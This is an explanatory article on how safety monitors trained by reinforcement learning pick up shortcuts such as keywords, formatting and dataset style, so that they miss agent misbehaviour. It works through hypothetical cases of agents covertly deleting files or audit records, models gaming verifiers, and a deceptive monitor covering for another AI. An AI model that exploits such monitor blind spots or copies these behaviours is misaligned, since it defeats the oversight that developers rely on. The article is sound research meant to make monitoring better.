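# Shortcut learning in AI monitors trained by reinforcement learning

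## What a trained monitor is and what counts as a shortcut

In AI safety, a monitor is a language model that reads the record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Companies run monitors because agents now write code, change files and send messages in far more sessions than people could read. Some monitors are general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. Others are smaller models that developers train for the job, often by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model answers examples for which the developer already has the correct verdict, and an algorithm makes the answers that were correct more likely.

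This training can fail through shortcut learning, in which the model bases its verdict on a surface feature, such as a word or a layout, that correlates with misbehaviour in the training data. The model then scores well on tests that resemble the training data and badly on others. Few researchers have studied this directly in agent monitors trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as classifiers that screen prompts and guardrails that screen chatbot conversations, so applying it to monitors is an inference.

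### What a monitor reads and returns

The monitor reads a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it ran, the files it opened), the results of those calls and, where the developer has it, the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and final outputs does far worse than monitoring the reasoning. The monitor outputs a verdict, which is either a label ("misbehaviour" or "benign") or a probability of misbehaviour. Many monitors also write a rationale, a few sentences or paragraphs of reasoning.

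Monitors are a type of guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes as an auxiliary model that assesses a main model's inputs or outputs without modifying that model. Well-known guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard read a single prompt or response. A transcript is harder to judge because whether a deletion command is right can depend on what the user asked for twenty steps earlier.

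Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor of this harder kind in *StepGuard*. It has 4 billion parameters and accepts either a finished transcript or an unfinished one with the agent's next proposed action, so that it can block the action before the agent takes it. It returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a risk category. For unsafe cases, it also identifies the unsafe step and explains the problem.

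StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of complete transcripts. OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 also reached 83.0%, and an open model with 397 billion parameters, about a hundred times StepGuard's size, reached 82.1%. These scores suggest that a much smaller model can be enough for a narrow job, although shortcuts can inflate benchmark scores.

The savings from using a small monitor matter because there can be so much activity to check. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It uses one of its strongest models for this, which many developers could not afford. Speed also matters if the monitor has to approve each action. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a delay of 556 to 734 milliseconds for language-model judges, compared with 32 milliseconds for a small recurrent network that is not a language model. A small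 model also fits on the developer's own hardware, which keeps source code and credentials in-house.

### One step of training

The plainest recipe comes from Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*. RSafe is a content guardrail: it reads a prompt, or a prompt with a chatbot's response, and never sees an agent's transcript. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 10,000 public examples, which they balanced between harmful and harmless. They skipped supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given outputs), so the model had no example rationales to copy. Moved over to agent monitoring, one step of their training would go like this:

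1. The developer takes a transcript with its label. Say the agent secretly deleted files, so the label is "misbehaviour".
2. The monitor writes several rollouts, each one a rationale followed by a verdict. RSafe uses four. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
3. A short program scores each rollout. The reward is α·*fmt* + (1 − α)·*acc*. Here *fmt* is 1 if the rollout has the required layout, and *acc* is 1 if the layout is right and the verdict also matches the label.
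4. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) updates the model, so that rollouts above the group's average reward become more likely and those below it less likely.

Zheng and colleagues do not report α. If it were 0.1, for example, a correct verdict would earn 1, a wrong verdict in the right layout would earn 0.1, and a rollout that breaks the layout would earn 0.

The reward does not depend on the content of the rationale. One rollout may point to the deletion command and another to an innocent phrase, but if both end in "misbehaviour", both get a reward of 1.

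This kind of training improves a monitor's verdicts. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot responses, RSafe's accuracy was 69.3% without reinforcement learning and 81.4% with it. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark the researchers kept out of training, the trained system reached 82.8% overall and 77.9% on the adversarial part. The researchers attribute the improvement to reasoning about safety policies. The WildGuardTest result fits that explanation, but some of the gain could still come from cues the datasets share, and accuracy alone cannot rule this out.

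*AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that checks agents for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. One version was trained with a verdict-only reward of 1 for a correct detection and 0 otherwise. It caught slightly more attacks on some datasets than a version trained with a text-similarity reward, but with a small loss in performance on clean tasks.

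### A monitor that follows the words "clean up"

Rewarding a monitor for correct verdicts can also reward it for using a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 training transcripts from a coding agent. The agent covertly deletes files in 500 of them, and the other 500 are benign. The phrase "clean up" occurs in 450 of the misbehaving transcripts and 50 of the benign ones. A monitor that flags all the transcripts containing the phrase, and only those, gets 900 of the 1,000 right.

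When the developer deploys the monitor, only 1% of sessions contain misbehaviour, and "clean up" occurs in 20% of sessions whether the agent misbehaves or not. Out of 10,000 sessions, the monitor flags 20 of the 100 that contain misbehaviour and 1,980 of the 9,900 benign ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Training data | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags | 450/500 = 90% | 20/100 = 20% |
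| False-positive rate | share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags | 50/500 = 10% | 1,980/9,900 = 20% |
| Precision | share of flagged transcripts that really contain misbehaviour | 450/500 = 90% | 20/2,000 = 1% |
| AUROC | chance that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | 90% | 79.4% |

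This monitor has only two scores, flag and no flag. In training, it ranks a random pair of one positive and one negative example correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties them with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In use, its AUROC is 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Precision falls for two reasons. The first is that misbehaviour is rare. Even if the phrase had still appeared in 90% of misbehaving sessions and 10% of benign ones, the monitor would have flagged 90 misbehaving sessions and 990 benign ones, for a precision of about 8%. A monitor with the same error rates and no shortcut would have the same precision. The second reason is that the phrase no longer predicts misbehaviour, which lowers precision from 8% to 1%. That is the base rate, the share of sessions that contain misbehaviour, so a flag from this monitor carries no information.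 The failure is easy to miss from the monitor's accuracy of 79.4% alone, but calling every session benign would score 99%.

The base rate may be even lower than 1%. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests.

### Defining the cue and the shortcut

The idea of shortcut learning predates language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped various failures under one name and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For example, image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on beaches. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with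 how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make its predictions.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. Their subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but the definition is general. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, here the cue, and call the label *y*. Then:

- in training, P(*y* | core, cue) ≠ P(*y* | core);
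- in use, P(*y* | core, cue) = P(*y* | core).

The cue adds information about the label during training and adds none afterwards. A predictor that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

Taken strictly, this definition excludes the "clean up" case. If the transcript plainly shows the covert deletion, the core part already determines the label, and the phrase adds no information even in training. A monitor may still rely on the phrase because it is easier to detect than a deletion buried in hundreds of tool calls. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a looser definition that fits monitors better. Under this definition, a feature's correlation with the label is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. For a monitor, a cue is a surface feature that correlates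 with the label in the training data but isn't part of the misbehaviour, and a shortcut is a learned rule that bases the verdict on a cue.

Whether a feature of a transcript is relevant or a shortcut depends on what the developer forbids. For example, a deletion command is itself the misbehaviour if the developer forbids all file deletion. If the rule covers only *covert* deletion, the deletion must also be concealed to count as misbehaviour. A monitor can then learn to use the command alone as a shortcut if no benign training transcript contains a deletion that the user asked for.

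### Where cues come from and what they look like

The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, whereas a photographer's signature on every waterbird picture comes only from how the pictures were collected. The phrase "clean up" could be either kind of correlation. If agents delete the wrong files mostly during tidying jobs, the phrase would keep some predictive value once the monitor is in use. If one generator wrote all the attack transcripts and used the phrase unusually often, the phrase would lose its predictive value outside that dataset.

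Keywords are the best-documented cue. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) finds that in data for training defences against prompt injection, trigger phrases such as "override system" are frequent in attacks and rare in benign samples. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares prompt guards on harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. The guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger and 10.62% of those with three. Two other guards, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, made no false alarms, so this sensitivity is avoidable. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) traces a similar sensitivity to training data whose harmless examples contain no harm words, so the words alone favour an "unsafe" verdict.

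A monitor can use length as a cue when, for example, agents that do a side task also take more steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a classifier that uses only a turn's role, position, length and markers for thoughts and actions. It identified the faulty turn in 63.1% of 320 naturally occurring agent failures, about as often as a classifier that used the words (58.1%). Length was one of four inputs, so how much it contributed is unknown.

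The clearest formatting cue comes from the same work and concerns judges that read agent transcripts. One benchmark creates failures by inserting a bad instruction into an agent's prompt at one step. In runs of the agent ALFAgent, the later steps contain no reasoning text, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the text says. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, and both scored 99.7–100%. When the researchers filled the empty fields after the error with task-related reasoning, the two models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while large models without the fine-tuning lost at most 9. These judges learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and their task was to locate a fault, not to detect misbehaviour. However, a reward for correct answers would have reinforced the same rule.

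Attack templates are another kind of cue. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) splits a typical jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety rules, into a reusable template and a replaceable payload. The template might be a role-play and the payload the harmful request inside it. A guard that learns to detect the role-play may flag a harmless request that uses the same template and miss the harmful request in a new one. Misbehaving transcripts generated by a single script could also share a template.

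Last, the source of the data can reveal the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists 18 datasets for training and testing malicious-prompt classifiers. AdvBench contains 520 prompts, all malicious, and SoftAge contains 1,000, none malicious. A classifier can label prompts from either dataset correctly by recognising the dataset's style. Zheng and colleagues' RSafe recipe partly guards against this by balancing harmful and harmless examples within each source dataset.

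### Shortcuts, ordinary errors and deception

Misreading an unusual shell command is an ordinary error and does not by itself show that a monitor has learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model learns by where they fail. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from elsewhere, so a random split into training and test sets does not expose them.

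Diagnosing a shortcut requires naming the cue and showing that verdicts depend on it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) measure this dependence in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. To apply their measure here, we compare pairs of transcripts that differ in whether they contain the phrase "clean up" but agree on whether files were covertly deleted. *S*(phrase) is the rate at which the monitor gives both transcripts in a pair the same verdict, minus the rate at which their labels agree. *S*(deletion) is the same quantity for pairs that differ in deletion but agree in the phrase. The shortcut bias is (*S*(deletion) − *S*(phrase))/2. For the phrase-following monitor, *S*(phrase) is 0 − 1 = −1 and *S*(deletion) is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bias is 1, the maximum. A monitor that is always right has a bias of 0.

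They prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature relative to it. Every imperfect monitor therefore takes shortcuts under their definition, so the term "shortcut" explains little until someone identifies the feature the monitor is using.

Shortcut learning also differs from deception. A deceptive monitor would recognise the deletion and report "benign" anyway, perhaps to protect another AI system. A monitor with a shortcut needs no such aim and may not have detected the deletion at all. Its rationale can still mislead unintentionally, by describing evidence that did not affect the verdict. The two are hard to tell apart from a single missed transcript, but editing that transcript can help. Inserting "clean up" changes the phrase-following monitor's verdict to "misbehaviour", while a monitor trying to hide the deletion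 would presumably still report "benign".

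## How rewarding only the verdict teaches cues and guesses

A monitor can learn to rely on the phrase "clean up" even when every label is correct and the training code has no bugs. When only the verdict is rewarded, the monitor gets the same reward for reacting to the phrase as for finding the deletion. A short formula gives how strongly GRPO reinforces each.

### The weight of a correct verdict

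Suppose the monitor writes several rollouts on one transcript, and each earns a reward *r* of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, the positive or negative weight that the rollout gets in the training update:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Both statistics are computed over the group. If a share *p* of the rollouts is right, the mean is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*), the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. A wrong rollout gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), minus the square root of the ratio of right to wrong rollouts. Mroueh (2025) derived both weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

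If 1 of 16 rollouts is right, its advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26. If 8 are right, each right one gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. Extra points for layout, as in RSafe, don't change these advantages once every rollout has the required layout. A correct verdict then earns 1 and a wrong one earns α, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of α.

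*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO applies this one advantage to every token of a rollout. If a monitor blames an innocent phrase in its rationale but happens to reach the right verdict, training reinforces the mistaken rationale along with the verdict.

Mroueh explains the large weight on rare successes by arguing that when a model seldom solves a problem, training should reinforce the few solutions it finds. That makes sense for a maths problem with an open answer, which is hard to get right by luck. A verdict is easier to get right by luck because it has only two possible values.

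### Lucky verdicts

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, separate the two ways of being right. Let *p*ᵣ be the probability that the model reaches the correct answer by reasoning, and *g* the probability that it is right when it does not. The total success rate is

*p* = *p*ᵣ + (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *g*

and reasoning accounts for a share *p*ᵣ/*p* of the successes. For a question with four options, *g* is about 1/4. For a two-way verdict it is 1/2. If a monitor's reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, its success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and reasoning accounts for only a third of that. Of 16 rollouts, about 3 would be right through reasoning and about 6 through luck, all with the same advantage.

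Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious", and they illustrate it with a lone correct rollout that gets an advantage of 3.87. Random guessing between two verdicts hardly ever produces that case, because 16 coin flips give exactly one correct verdict in only about one of every 4,096 groups. At a success rate of 60%, the weights are moderate, at 0.82 for correct rollouts and −1.22 for incorrect ones. For a monitor, the number of rewarded rollouts that are lucky matters more than the size of any single weight.

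Rewarding only the verdict can still favor reasoning over guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely if the groups are large and correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The monitor above meets the second condition, since its reasoning always gives the right verdict and its guesses are right half the time. Its reasoned rollouts get an average advantage of 0.82. Its guesses get 0.82 half the time and −1.22 the other half, which averages −0.20. Lucky guesses therefore add noise, but training discourages guessing on average.

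Wen and colleagues support the theorem with experiments on maths problems, in which an automated judge checked the reasoning as well as the answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its base model on this stricter measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But maths problems are a favourable test, because bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

Software vulnerability detection is closer to monitoring, since a detector also returns a yes-or-no verdict with a rationale. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) examined 400 answers about code with known flaws from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 138 answers, but named the wrong type of flaw in 122 of them. Only about 15 of the 138 explained the actual flaw, including answers that named the wrong type but described the right cause. Training that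 rewards correct labels would have rewarded all 138.

The researchers then tried such a reward, +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The model ended up worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning alone. Rewards based on a judge model's assessment of the explanation worked better. The final model, trained with rewards of this kind, correctly handled 21.1% of test pairs, each made up of a flawed program and its repaired version, compared with 15.0% after fine-tuning alone.

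Their main score also requires the right explanation for the flawed program, so the decline under the label reward is good evidence that explanations got worse but weaker evidence that the labels did. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline. It is hardly an independent replication, because it uses the same base model and all three researchers behind *From SFT to RL* also worked on it.

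### When following the phrase earns more

Wen and colleagues' condition can fail when the training data contain a cue. In the "clean up" example, the phrase indicates the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 training transcripts. A monitor that follows the phrase gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that reads carefully and is right 80% of the time gets 0.8. Following the phrase gets a higher reward whenever careful reading is right less than 90% of the time. In the theorem's terms, β is 0.9 and α is lower.

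GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same transcript, so a conclusion based on averages over the whole dataset needs checking. A simple test case is groups of 16 in which 15 rollouts follow the phrase and one reads carefully, assuming that careful reading is equally accurate on all transcripts.

On the 900 transcripts where the phrase points to the correct verdict, the careful rollout cannot gain. If it is right, all 16 rollouts score the same and there is no update. If it is wrong, it gets −3.87. On the other 100 transcripts, where the phrase misleads, the careful rollout gets +3.87 if it is right, and there is no update if it is wrong.

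| Accuracy of careful reading | Transcripts that reinforce it (+3.87) | Transcripts that discourage it (−3.87) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 180 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 |

The break-even point is 90% here too, and a monitor early in training may well be below it. Even the fully trained RSafe was below it on BeaverTails, whose inputs are much shorter than agent transcripts.

Improving the monitor's reading later may not undo the damage quickly. Suppose the monitor's careful reading is now always correct, but it reads carefully in only 1 rollout out of 100 and follows the phrase in the rest. The 900 transcripts where the phrase works give no update, because every rollout is right. Each of the other 100 gives an update only if the monitor reads carefully in some but not all of its 16 rollouts. *VeriGate* gives the chance of no update as *p*¹⁶ + (1 − *p*)¹⁶, where *p* is the chance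 that a rollout is right. With *p* = 0.01, that is 85%, so only about 15 of the 1,000 transcripts train the monitor to stop following the phrase. If it reads carefully in 1 rollout out of 1,000, fewer than 2 transcripts do.

The rare careful rollout gets a large weight of 3.87, but it is the only correct one in its group, whereas a balanced group has eight correct rollouts with a weight of 1 each. By the formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), the total weight on the correct side, divided by the group size, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.24 for a group with one correct rollout and 0.5 for a balanced one. The pressure toward careful reading is still above zero, and it grows as careful reading becomes more common, so a model trained for long enough could stop relying on the shortcut. But a developer watching the training curve would see accuracy level off at around 90% and might reasonably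 stop there.

Experiments provide some evidence that a model can lose ability in this way. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on tasks with a deliberate loophole, either an implicit hint in the data or a bias in the reward. Training continued until the model earned more reward than one trained without the loophole. By then, it had learned to exploit the loophole and reasoned worse than the other model.

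### Tags that triggered needless searches

The most informative experiment on cues under GRPO concerns an agent's choice of tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also RSafe's base model, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, which usually call for a search, and half were maths problems from DeepMath, which usually call for Python. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

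In each run the researchers added one tag to every question of one kind. Three tags suggested searching: a fake web-index label, the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the word "CODE". None of the tags affected whether a question needed a tool.

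To test the agent, the researchers gave it each question with and without the tag and compared how often it used the tool. The table shows how often the agent searched on maths problems after training with search tags on the factual questions. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the researchers kept out of training.

| Tag used in training | DeepMath, without → with tag | GSM8K, without → with tag |
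|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest rise in search rate was 39.2 percentage points. In agents trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points, so the habit came from the training. It was also easy to miss, since the agent that searched on 40% of the tagged GSM8K problems still got 83.0% of them right, compared with 84.4% without the tag. The answer-format instruction, however, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 12 points.

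Training the agent with code tags on the maths problems did not noticeably increase its use of Python on tagged factual questions. On Natural Questions, Python use changed by −0.3 points with the notebook header and +0.7 with "CODE". The change with the script line was +5.2 points, but an agent trained without tags already showed +4.1.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the tags, putting the code tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths. The agent was learning the factual questions well, yet the code tags raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The search tags on maths produced no clear rise in needless Python use. The strong effect appeared only when the agent was learning to use the tool and the tag's meaning suited that tool.

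The researchers then varied the correlation for one tag, the answer-format instruction. At 100%, when all the tagged training questions were factual, the tag raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80% the rise was about 12 points. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 to 2 points. "Clean up" has a correlation of 90% on the same measure, since 450 of the 500 training transcripts that contain it show misbehavior. That is in the range where the tag had an effect. The drop between 80% and 70% comes from one tag and one 30-step training run at each level, which is too little evidence for a developer to consider a 70% cue safe.

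Yang and colleagues removed the habit by rewarding the tool choice itself. In their tool-necessity reward, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judges for each tool call whether a competent model could answer the question without that tool. Each unnecessary call lowers the agent's reward by 0.5. With this reward, the tags raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%. The results cover maths problems, on which the agent almost stopped searching, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it.

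### A hard task or a learned skill?

Yang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts formed only for the tool the agent had learned to use. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. This is some evidence against a common view that models take shortcuts because the real task is too hard for them.

There is also good evidence for the common view. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which they had to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. Such a list passes a checker that tests only the given trains, but unlike a real rule, it fails once the researchers rename the trains. Across all models, the researchers counted 40 of these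 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also trained two identical models by reinforcement learning, each with a different checker. The model trained with the simple checker took more and more shortcuts, while the one trained with the checker that renamed the trains took almost none.

The two findings are compatible if shortcut learning depends on whether the shortcut behaviour already earns reward. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. The models in the logic study could already write lists, and lists earned full reward when the model found no rule. In the tool study, training was making searches on factual questions more likely, and the tag was present each time. Training on the maths problems achieved little, so no behaviour was becoming more frequent that the model could link to a tag. "Competence" may also be the wrong word for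 the difference, since accuracy started at around 45% on both tasks and the tasks differed in how much the agent improved.

This interpretation goes beyond what the tool study tested. The study had only two tasks, each with its own tool, so the task, the tool and the amount of learning all varied together. Training an agent that does improve at using Python, with code tags on its problems, would separate these factors.

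A monitor may be vulnerable in both ways. Judging a long transcript is hard, but from the first rollout the monitor can answer "misbehaviour" and be rewarded about half the time on balanced data. It also doesn't need to learn to use a tool before it can start basing its verdict on a cue.

### From tool choice to verdicts

The training method carries over directly to monitors. It uses GRPO, rewards only the final outcome, and starts from a kind of base model that developers use for guardrails. A developer can also run the paired test on a monitor by adding and removing a suspected cue. The size of the effect does not carry over, and it could be larger or smaller in a monitor.

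Shortcuts may be weaker in monitors than in search agents. A search agent usually loses no reward for a needless search, because it can ignore the results and still answer correctly. A monitor that follows a misleading cue gives the wrong verdict and loses the reward, so training on transcripts that break the correlation discourages the shortcut, even if only weakly.

On the other hand, the agent learned to use the tags even though it had little need for them, since a 7-billion-parameter model can tell a trivia question from a maths problem without help. If the same happens with verdicts, a monitor could start to rely on "clean up" even when its careful reading is right more than 90% of the time. The break-even calculation shows when the reward favours a cue, but a monitor above that point may still learn the cue.

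It is also uncertain how much a cue's meaning matters. "Clean up" suits deletion and "override system" suits an attack, so these phrases resemble the search tags that worked. But it would be risky to conclude that meaningless cues are harmless, because the judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on labels relied on which fields of a transcript were empty, and did so almost perfectly.

### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which changes how the advantage is calculated. Every correct rollout gets the same weight, usually 1, however many others in its group are correct. Each wrong rollout gets a weight of −(correct rollouts / wrong rollouts), so the weights in a group still add up to zero. The change takes a few lines of code and needs no extra model.

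The researchers tested SignBalance on maths and on question answering with a search tool. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks was 34.2% with GRPO and 36.6% with SignBalance. The largest gains, about 6 points each, were on SAT-Math and AQuA, which are both multiple-choice. This fits the idea that lucky guesses are the problem. On MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, accuracy fell by 3 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8% to 43.8%. A search agent trained with SignBalance reached 37.8%, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, an existing method with the same base model and training data.

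These are modest improvements. DAPO, an earlier variant of GRPO, reached 36.3% in the smaller maths experiment. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same eight benchmarks, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. They did not measure whether reasoning improved, but they show two examples in which it became more consistent with the answer. In one, the model trained with GRPO worked out that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107 but then chose the letter of a different option, while the SignBalance model chose the right letter.

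Wang and colleagues tested no two-way verdicts and no deliberate cues, and for a monitor that already follows a cue the formula looks unhelpful. SignBalance fixes the weight of correct rollouts only. The weight of wrong ones still depends on the group:

| Right rollouts out of 16 | GRPO: each right / each wrong | SignBalance: each right / each wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 1 / −0.07 |
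| 8 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 1 / −15 |

In the "clean up" example with one careful rollout per group, GRPO gives that rollout +3.87 for catching a misleading phrase and −3.87 for being wrong when the phrase is right, while SignBalance gives it +1 and −15. Under SignBalance, careful reading would therefore have to be right more than 99% of the time before training favoured it over the phrase, compared with 90% under GRPO. These figures are calculated from the formula, and actual training software limits how far one update can move the model. SignBalance is right to discount a lone correct rollout if it was a lucky guess, but that rollout may instead be the only one in the group that read the transcript.

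## Choosing the size of the monitor: are small models more prone to shortcuts?

In the "clean up" example, the monitor gains reward by following the phrase only while its careful reading is less accurate than the phrase. Larger models usually read better, so a small monitor may be the riskier choice, but that depends on three separate questions: whether small models detect less misbehaviour, whether they rely more on cues, and whether training can close either gap. Most published comparisons measure detection, so they are evidence only on the first question.

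A monitor can be inaccurate without relying on a cue. Suppose a small monitor is right on 75% of the 1,000 training transcripts, whether or not the phrase points to the correct verdict. A larger monitor is right on 98% of the 900 transcripts where the phrase points to the correct verdict and on 60% of the 100 where it misleads. The larger monitor is more accurate overall, at 94.2%, but it relies on the phrase and the small one does not.

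### What small models miss before training

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as misbehaviour monitors, using prompts alone. The benchmark has 3,010 samples, with one misbehaving and one benign response for each task. Most open models missed a large share of the misbehaviour, up to about 70%, while proprietary models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed much less.

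This is weak evidence about size, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their proprietary models. Comparisons among open models give mixed results. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model mentioned, was among the worst at catching misbehaviour. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed far more of it than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning version of the same size, and Llama 3.1 raised many false alarms at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

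*CoT-Guard* (May 2026) studies monitors that look for hidden objectives, meaning goals that an agent pursues in its code although the user never asked for them. One reason small models fail to flag these objectives is that they often notice them but mistake them for part of the user's request, an error called task misattribution. Suppose the user asks for a tidier log folder and the agent also deletes the audit records. The monitor might mention the deletion in its rationale as one of the steps the user wanted.

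In task misattribution, the monitor finds the relevant passage but misjudges how it relates to the request. This differs from a shortcut because it doesn't have to involve a surface feature. A developer can distinguish the two with a paired test, for example by removing the words "as requested" from the agent's reasoning. If the verdict changes, the monitor may be relying on those words as a cue for "benign".

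### How CoT-Guard trained a small monitor

The *CoT-Guard* researchers started from a model with 4 billion parameters and trained it in two stages. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three explicit hidden objectives, then GRPO on three subtle ones. The reward in the second stage depends on more than the verdict:

- On a transcript with a hidden objective, a flag earns 1 if the monitor identifies the right evidence.
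- Noticing the objective without flagging it earns 0.5.
- On a benign transcript, raising no flag earns 1.

The half point for noticing the objective directly addresses task misattribution. Suppose one rollout in a group of four notices the objective and the other three miss it completely, earning 0. The standard GRPO formula gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the first had correctly flagged the objective instead, its advantage would still be +1.73. Later in training, when two rollouts flag the objective with the right evidence and two only notice it, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore rewards noticing while flags are rare and discourages noticing without flagging once flags are common.

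The evidence condition also reduces the reward for relying on the phrase "clean up". A rollout that flags a transcript because of the phrase but points to the wrong passage does not get the full point.

The researchers then tested the monitor on nine hidden objectives that it had not seen in training. These are the average scores when the monitors could read both the agent's reasoning and its code:

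| Monitor | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4B base model | 13.4 |
| SFT only | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's score by 53.5 points, and running SFT first added another 8.8. The finished monitor scored 19.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 and 8.1 points lower than Gemini-3-Flash. Including hard training samples raised the score by 26.0 and 20.9 points in two comparisons. However, the score on edge cases was close to zero, so a monitor with a good average score can still miss almost every case of one kind of misbehaviour.

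This is strong evidence that training can close much of the detection gap, but weaker evidence about which cues the monitors learned to use. Learning words specific to the three or six training objectives would not have helped much on nine new ones. Learning a style common to all the transcripts could have, and the averages can't rule that out.

### Training does not always carry over

Yang, Hu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they used SFT on a model of the same size. They built a corpus of 153,581 samples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the whole corpus and, separately, on parts of it. Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate on that category from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on 3% of benign samples. The same monitor missed 86% of the samples in which code gamed its specification, for example by exploiting a weak test.

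After training on all the data, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the base model. Training on sycophancy in question answering lowered misses almost everywhere, but the monitor then flagged between 64% and 93% of benign samples. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, so doubling the size did not solve the problem.

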